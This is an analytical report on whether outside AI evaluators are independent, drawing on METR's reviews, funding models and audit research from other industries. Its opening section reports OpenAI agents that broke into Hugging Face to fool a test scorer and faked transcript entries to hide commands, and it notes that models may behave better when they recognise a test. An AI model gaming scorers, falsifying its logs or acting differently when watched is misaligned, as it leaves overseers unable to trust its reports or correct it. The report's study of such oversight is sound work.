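OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. This period covered the attack on Hugging Face but excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May. It also excluded what the agents did to OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. METR stated these limits in its report, so readers could see that it had not assessed how well OpenAI handled the incident.

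The investigators first planned to be at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. A search like that tends to find agents that took part in the attack and miss those that only helped prepare it.

In their first private report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put its datasets together. The company invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify this and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete. OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and provided 1,196 transcripts, this time selected with a simple search for use of the main message board. The two sets overlapped somewhat and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

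The extra data changed how they understood "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. To check how complete the new set was, they searched it for the agents that had written 100 random messages. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though some of those agents' transcripts had parts missing.

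The return visits addressed some of the access concerns raised by Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI, whom the company later dismissed. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the data voluntarily. But a report written after the planned two days would have been based on a much narrower selection, and readers would have had little way to know what was missing.

The investigators found that the agents seemed more interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked than in stealing solutions to the test. In July, The Decoder had reported, citing OpenAI, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal those solutions. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it.

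Some agents learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they saw were obvious, small-scale tests, but they could not rule out more skilful fakes. This is a problem for anyone investigating AI agents because transcripts are usually the main evidence of what agents did.

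METR could not run the model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could question staff, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

They also had too much text to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse most of it. OpenAI provided this access free of charge, and METR estimated its value at about $400,000. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. The investigators did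 not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR said that, apart from what it noted in the text, no redaction was important to its conclusions.

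Besides influencing redactions, OpenAI gave feedback that led the investigators to make corrections and change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

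The footnote is important evidence because in it the evaluators themselves describe a real case of the pressure that critics of voluntary access had predicted. It doesn't show that they changed or dropped a finding. Some of OpenAI's feedback probably made the report more accurate, since its staff knew the systems involved. But emphasis and tone affect how serious an incident seems, and without the private drafts readers can't tell which changes corrected mistakes and which spared the company embarrassment.

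### Who could change the text

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had clearer terms. The four participating companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR also wrote a private report for each company (METR, 2026). The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the public report itself.

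Anthropic had more power over the reviews of March and May 2026, because it could veto publication as well as ask for redactions. METR accepted the veto because the two organisations were still trying out the process, but it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

The table compares what developers were entitled to do with what METR, or in the last case Anthropic, said about the changes.

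| METR publication | Developer's power over it | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Review before publication | Cuts to checklist details, reasoning extracts and some context; no effect on conclusions or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's first risk report, October 2025 | Review before publication | None |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | One minor issue reworded |
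| Review on automated research, May 2026 | Redaction and veto | None |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approval of non-public evidence | No important redactions except those noted in the text |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Approval by legal and communications staff | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Redactions, corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |
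| Review on automated research, November 2026 | Redaction | Removal of much of the most important evidence |

A developer's formal power over a review is a poor predictor of how much the developer changes it. Anthropic had the power to stop the March and May reviews but asked for almost no changes, whereas it cut a great deal from the November review using only redactions. One likely reason is that METR had seen much more sensitive information by November. Limiting developers to redactions would prevent them from vetoing an evaluator's conclusions, but it would not guarantee that the public could see the evidence for those conclusions.

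### Refusals, private findings and internal teams

METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 entries up to November 2025, and includes only evaluations that took place and that METR could discuss. Ten were partnerships, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic models. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without company involvement. METR says xAI has also given it access, but the list includes no xAI models.

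The list doesn't include reasons for these gaps. A developer may have refused an evaluation, METR may not have asked, or the two may have failed to agree on terms. Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report in 2026, so their absence before then doesn't prove that they were unwilling. An evaluator that wants to keep negotiating has little reason to publicise a refusal.

Many findings also stay private. OpenAI received more detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack than the public did, and each company in the Frontier Risk Report received its own report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist. In March 2026, METR assessed the five passages Anthropic had removed from its risk report, but not whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared only in private messages.

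It is even harder to know what internal teams would have disclosed without METR. Anthropic published its own staff's review of its first risk report alongside METR's, so it was already willing to release some internal criticism. Before METR reviewed the risk report, Anthropic had also disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that five employees initially gave less reassuring answers in the survey. METR added that one of them had never directly answered the question.

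Anthropic's staff might eventually have discovered the pressure on the models' chain of thought without METR's question. OpenAI wrote its own report on the Hugging Face attack, but that report drew on METR's investigation, so readers can't tell by comparing the two what the company would have published alone.

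## Studies of auditors and sponsored research in other industries

Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of AI evaluators who depend on a developer and evaluators who don't, giving both groups similar models and checking their reports against a known answer. METR's published work doesn't provide this comparison, because developers chose to give METR access and no second team examined the same evidence on different terms. The best evidence on how dependence affects evaluators comes from other industries, especially an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

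### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of these plants hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

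*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800. For $480, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Plants could also shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

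The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
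- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges did not audit plants of this kind, so they had no clients in the sample to please.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

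The table gives the results for all the pollutants together. Because the pollutants have different units, the results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely readings vary.

| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with re-checks | 29 percentage points too many | 5 percentage points too many |
| Average level that auditors reported, compared with re-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 standard deviations too low |
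| Average pollution about six months after the last audits | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Readings within the limit at that time | 57% | 60% (could be chance) |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so honest auditors replacing dishonest ones can't explain the drop. The researchers also compared these firms' reports directly with re-checks, but they had far fewer readings to use, and the estimated improvement was smaller and less certain.

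The effect on pollution is also less certain than the effect on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings only slightly over it.

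Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. On 23 January 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment and re-checks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the treatment group got every part of the new system, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. Without re-checks of the readings, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient firm would keep winning business despite the re-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

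There is weaker evidence about the individual parts of the new system. Auditors' pay was tied to accuracy only from the second year, when the pollution they reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed too. Re-checks may also have had their own effect, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked another plant they audited.

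The experiment combined four reforms, so it supports any one of them less strongly than it supports the whole set. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool, for example, would copy only one of the four.

### Factory audits and company-funded trials

Research in other industries covers many more audits and studies, but it can't separate cause from coincidence as well as a random draw can.

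Multinational companies often require their suppliers to meet standards for working conditions, and hire auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large auditing firm carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

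This fits the results from Gujarat, but nobody recounted the violations at these factories, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply treat their workers better. Still, audits in this industry have missed obvious dangers. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. They suggest that returning auditors tend to look for the problems they already know about, and may come to see things as the managers do. This is a concern for an evaluator like METR, which has reviewed successive Anthropic risk reports, and for bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But METR's knowledge of a company probably helps it ask better questions, and a rule that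 forced evaluators to move on would lose some of that knowledge.

Less experienced and less well-trained teams also reported fewer violations. A completely independent evaluator can still miss problems for lack of skill, so it would be a mistake to judge evaluators by independence alone.

Medical research offers a closer parallel to developers' own testing, because drug companies pay for many of the studies of their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if 60 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would.

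Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked and low for conclusions. It had only four papers on harms, and their combined result was too imprecise to show a difference.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Cochrane inferred an industry bias that the standard checks don't detect.

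A sponsor might produce such a bias by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or with too low a dose of a strong one. But companies may also pay for trials mainly when they have good reason to think a drug works. That would produce more favourable results without any bias, and a comparison of published studies can't fully rule out this explanation.

A developer has similar choices. It can run a careful test and still mislead readers if it picked an easy question or tested the model only with its safeguards on. There was a similar mismatch between results and conclusions when Anthropic presented its staff survey on Opus 4.6 as unanimous.

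### Bias that auditors don't notice

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their figures were false. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) focuses more on auditors who mean to be honest. It describes "moral seduction", in which pressure to favour a client builds up gradually and most professionals don't notice that it is affecting their conclusions. They think their decisions are justified and that outsiders exaggerate the problem.

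This is a theory, supported by earlier psychological research and by examples from business. One example is stockbrokers' analysts, whose employers often wanted business from the companies the analysts rated. In 2000, the NASDAQ index dropped 41%, but 99% of the analysts' recommendations were still to buy or hold. This suggests the analysts were biased, though it doesn't show whether they knew it.

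Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared people's public statements with their private judgements. Being affiliated with an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were biased in the same way as their public statements, so they apparently believed what they were saying.

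If this is right, an evaluator's sincere statement that a developer did not influence its conclusions is fairly weak evidence. METR has made several such statements. In a footnote in the Hugging Face report, it also acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies. This shows more self-awareness than we would expect from the theory, but people who notice one influence may still miss others. The same doubt applies more strongly to internal safety teams.

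Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that disclosure is enough. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to stop auditors from selling various consulting services to the companies they audited. After heavy lobbying by the accounting firms, it settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. The requirement did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, both audited by Arthur Andersen. Enron had to revise its profits down by $650 million and WorldCom by $9 billion.

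Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to inspect auditors. The act also required audit firms to change the partner in charge of a company's audit every five years, but the company could keep the same firm. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that the act's rules on independence improved the appearance of independence more than independence itself. Disclosing funding or describing redactions helps readers judge an AI evaluator's work, but it doesn't change the evaluator's incentives.

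The Gujarat results are more encouraging. A change in incentives made auditors there much more truthful, although some of the same psychologists had argued that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But judging whether a model's risk is "low" or "very low" leaves much more room for self-deception than taking a pollution reading does.

### Independence by permission

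Meta's studies of the 2020 US election are closer to AI evaluation, because the outside researchers needed a technology company's private data. Meta worked with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political attitudes and behaviour. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their papers' conclusions, but Meta's staff handled the raw data.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's outside rapporteur, observed the work and wrote about it in *Science* in 2023. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model for others. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission". He also pointed out that outsiders don't know what information they are missing about a company's systems, and that the company has no clear incentive to tell them.

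Wagner's description fits much of METR's work. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR got fuller data only because OpenAI agreed to provide it. A plant in the Gujarat experiment had much less power over its auditor, because it could not choose the auditor or dismiss one who reported a violation.

Wagner's verdict is one observer's judgement of one project, with no comparison group. But it shows that a company can let researchers write what they like and still have a great deal of control over what they can find out.

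### How far the findings apply to AI

The studies are better evidence about the direction of AI evaluators' bias than about its size. The auditors in Gujarat often seem to have invented readings, and nothing in METR's published record looks like that. METR also takes no payment from AI companies, so it lacks the Gujarat auditors' most obvious motive. But it needs access, and a developer can choose who gets it, much as a plant under the old system could choose its auditor.

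#### Is there a true value to re-check?

The researchers in Gujarat could tell which auditors were lying because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. Such checks are rare even outside AI. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, notes that researchers generally can't observe whether auditors are telling the truth.

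A second evaluator could check some AI results in a similar way by running the same tests on the same version of a model, with the same harness and budget. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should reassess a model whenever the developer updates it, so a fair re-check would require the developer to keep the old version available. The old version isn't always available, as METR found in the Hugging Face investigation.

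Re-running a test can show that an evaluator reported a score honestly, but not that the score means what the evaluator thinks. For example, a second team could have reproduced all of METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol without learning which way of counting the model's cheating was right. Other conclusions don't depend on a score, such as an expert's judgment that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer. A second expert can read the same evidence and agree, but both may be wrong.

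Plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day and switch it off afterwards. An AI model that recognises a test may similarly behave better during the test than afterwards, and a second test would not help if the model recognised that one too.

Researchers could get around the lack of a true value by creating one. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes the thing under observation and checks whether the monitor reports it. With AI, researchers could train a hidden flaw into some models and give them to evaluators randomly assigned to work on different terms. They could then see whether evaluators who relied on a developer's goodwill reported fewer of the flaws. The field lacks a controlled comparison of this kind, although an evaluator who is good at finding planted flaws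 may not be as good at finding real ones.

#### Are there enough evaluators?

Random assignment works only if one auditor can replace another. In the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and all of them took the same standard measurements. AI has only a few experienced outside evaluators, and they specialise. METR couldn't easily take over SecureBio's biology tests, and random assignment would change very little if only one or two evaluators were qualified.

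An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. METR spent 11 weeks on its November 2026 review of Anthropic, whereas an auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where such learning is expensive, as in financial auditing. An outside body could appoint an AI evaluator for a fixed term, so that the developer could not replace the evaluator after an unfavorable report.

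Short and colleagues cite research that auditors become more lax when they face more competition, and AI developers with many evaluators to choose from could avoid the strictest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Evaluators in a small field have more reason to be honest, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without a regulator.

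An experiment like the one in Gujarat, which divided 473 plants into two large groups, would also be harder to run in frontier AI because only a few companies train frontier models. Researchers would probably have to randomise individual evaluations instead of developers, and a developer that disliked one evaluator's report could still treat the next evaluator differently.

#### Can evaluators report without revealing secrets?

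The evidence in an AI evaluation can reveal a lot about how a model was made, which is how Anthropic justified its cuts to METR's November review. By comparison, a pollution reading reveals little about how a factory makes its products.

But the Gujarat auditors sent their reports to a regulator that could check them and punish the plant, so they did not need to publish anything. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI, where the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report and everyone else would get a summary or redacted version. A regulator with the full version of METR's review could have checked the reasoning that Anthropic kept from the public.

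Under such an arrangement, the public would have to trust the regulator instead of the developer, and that trust could be misplaced. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had received audit reports for over a decade but reviewed them mostly as a formality, because it believed they were inaccurate.

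## Who pays evaluators, and other conflicts of interest

AI evaluators have no central pool of money like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment. They depend on donors, developers, investors or governments, each of which can influence them in a different way.

| Funding model | Example | Sums | Pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | METR | About $71 million in commitments in six months to August 2026; $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | To study the risks that donors care about |
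| Donations | AVERI | $7.5 million at its launch in January 2026 | To favour policies that suit its funders |
| Fees from developers | Scale AI; SecureBio for some assessments | Set by contract | To win the next assignment |
| Investment | Vals AI | $40 million round in August 2026 | To grow and earn a return |
| Direct payment for embedded work | Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | At least $1 billion expected from each company over five years | To keep the contract and Accenture's other business with Anthropic |
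| Government budget | UK AISI | £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became UK AISI | To follow ministers' priorities |
| Pooled fund (proposed) | AI Assessment Fund | About $10 million to $50 million from each large company | To satisfy whoever runs the fund |

### Donations to METR and AVERI

METR's funding has grown quickly. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, the latest year for which METR had filed a tax return. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. But METR clearly raised far more than it had recently been looking for. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

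Salaries are one reason METR needs so much money. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explains that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for a developer, and the salaries developers pay have risen very fast.

METR names many supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Having many donors should make it easier for METR to manage without any one of them, but its list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether a few donors provide most of the money. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects its confidentiality levels cover.

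METR has become stricter about whose money it takes. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction.

AVERI accepts money from current and former employees of developers, though not from executives. Kahn reports that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI risks, and Fathom, a policy non-profit that wants governments to license independent evaluators. Both have an interest in making audits more common. AVERI doesn't audit anyone, so its funders' interest can't bias a verdict on a particular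 model, but it could influence AVERI's recommendations for more auditing.

Donors concerned about AI catastrophes tend to support organisations that look for catastrophic risks. An evaluator that kept finding little to worry about might struggle to raise money from them, which can push it to overstate risks. Dependence on developers pushes it to understate them, and the two pressures don't necessarily cancel out.

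### Free models and computing credits

METR refuses developers' money but uses their models for free, as it has since its early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentions that developers had given METR non-public access and computing credits for research on evaluations.

Some free access is hard to object to, because an evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, and charging for access could price out small evaluators. Kahn notes that under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks.

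However, METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise from donors. Barnes wrote that several developers provided this access even when METR was not evaluating anything for them, and she listed it as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR calls the amount of free access it receives "significant" but gives no total in its account of its funding. The free access for the Hugging Face investigation alone was worth about $400,000, equal to 3% of METR's contributions in 2024. Publishing a yearly total for each developer would help readers.

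After its recent fundraising, METR could probably pay for much of its use of public models. Donors can also cover such costs directly. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds tests, lists in *Funders* a $600,000 gift in July 2026 for its computing budget. But money can't replace access to unreleased models, so METR would still need developers' goodwill.

### Fees, investors and public budgets

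An evaluator that charges developers risks losing a customer whenever it publishes a bad result. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment wasn't enough to make an auditor independent if it could run out of work after an unfavourable report. Even if an evaluator bars payment that depends on the result, as SecureBio does, a developer can still decide not to hire it again.

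Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, thinks that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work. Fathom helped draft a bill on licensed evaluators, so he has an interest in saying this, but his reasoning fits what happened among auditors in Gujarat.

Vals AI builds tests of how well models perform in particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors can support a young company while it has few customers, but they eventually expect it to make money. The pressure on an evaluator then depends on who its customers are. A bank choosing between models wants to know their faults, whereas a developer may prefer a high score that it can advertise.

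Government institutes don't need to win customers, but ministers may want AI companies to invest in their country, and a new government can cut an institute's budget or change its priorities. Public funding also doesn't guarantee access to models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* links to a report that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, the first time the institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release.

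### Accenture's work for Anthropic

Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. This includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture says Faculty has experience testing models for leading AI developers.

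According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. This is a forecast of each company's own spending, not a fee, but Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work.

Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Its $1 billion, spread evenly over five years, would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of that revenue. A company this size could survive losing Anthropic as a customer much more easily than a small evaluator could.

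But Accenture already had a large business partnership with Anthropic. TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000 employee training program* describes a joint business group that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and put the model into clients' systems. Accenture would also give tens of thousands of its developers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that this is the tool's largest deployment.

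Accenture earns money by helping other companies use Claude. If Faculty reported a serious flaw in the model, Accenture might find it harder to sell that help. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron. Nothing suggests that Faculty has softened a finding, but Anthropic could have avoided this conflict by choosing a firm that didn't sell services based on Claude.

Anthropic acknowledged that the field had no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company said long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, a position it had taken in June in its Advanced AI Framework. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that until then, Anthropic planned to use different arrangements for different evaluators. METR, for example, would use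 its own funding.

Paying Accenture directly let Anthropic start without waiting for a fund that might take years to create, and Anthropic was open about the arrangement. The agreement also allows Accenture to work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The same post lists Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture as a whole may meet this standard, since it has about 9,000 clients, but the team that Anthropic pays to evaluate it has a weaker claim to independence.

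### What counts as independent

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
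- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

METR appears to meet all three conditions. Developers give it free tokens, which are a benefit but not commercial business in the usual sense. SecureBio's rules satisfy the first and third conditions. It sometimes charges fees, but these are for the evaluation itself, so they probably don't break the second.

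Accenture meets the first condition but not the second, because its business with Claude is significant. Whether it meets the third depends on its contract. UK AISI easily meets the first and third, though other parts of the British government may do business with the companies it tests. Whether Vals AI meets the second depends on what else it sells to developers. The conditions don't apply to AVERI, because it doesn't evaluate models.

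These conditions would still let a developer choose its own evaluator, pay it a flat fee and replace it after a harsh report. They also don't cover free model access, personal friendships, or shares that an evaluator's staff kept from an earlier job at a developer.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers more of an evaluator's work. SecureBio helped write the standard and explains how SecureBio meets each of its five main requirements. SecureBio's current review for Anthropic is a complication, because NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

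| AEF-1 requirement | How SecureBio says it meets it | Recent practice at SecureBio and METR |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Asks for models close to their release version and for versions without safeguards; says publicly if access was too limited | SecureBio had four business days to test Astra; METR reports its own limits |
| Minimal conflicts of interest | Refuses payment tied to results and control by developers; discloses funding and other conflicts | METR takes no fees and has disclosed its staff's social ties |
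| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review; METR needed OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the tests it ran, the settings, the access it had and the results | METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained why they differed |
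| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and intellectual property, but not unfavourable results; says whether cuts matter | METR says whether cuts matter, but Anthropic removed important evidence from its November 2026 review |

SecureBio and METR both do well on disclosure but less well on access and autonomy, where developers have much of the control. An evaluator can follow AEF-1 by disclosing that it had too little time, but disclosing this doesn't improve the test. SecureBio's rule against hiding unfavourable results could conflict with Anthropic's right to approve publication, although Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the current review.

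Accenture might find AEF-1 easier to meet than the letter's conditions. According to SecureBio, the standard requires an evaluator to disclose a conflict such as other business with the developer, but not to give up that business. Accenture would still need control over its analysis and conclusions. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

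### METR's ties to Anthropic

METR avoids the most obvious financial conflicts, but critics say it is too close to Anthropic in other ways. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that METR employs former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. According to The Straits Times, former White House AI adviser David Sacks is among those who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

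Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules on independence.

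This is a fair criticism, since people often fail to notice how an affiliation affects their judgement. But few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned by working at a developer, so a ban on all personal ties would exclude much of the available expertise. METR could more easily keep people off reviews of companies where they have close friends, or move out of the shared offices.

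Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The second problem exists because the arrangement is voluntary, so it would remain if Anthropic replaced METR with evaluators it had no ties to.

The claims about investors are harder to assess. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged in September 2026 that Anthropic shares connected to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund METR through the philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos repeated the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not check it.

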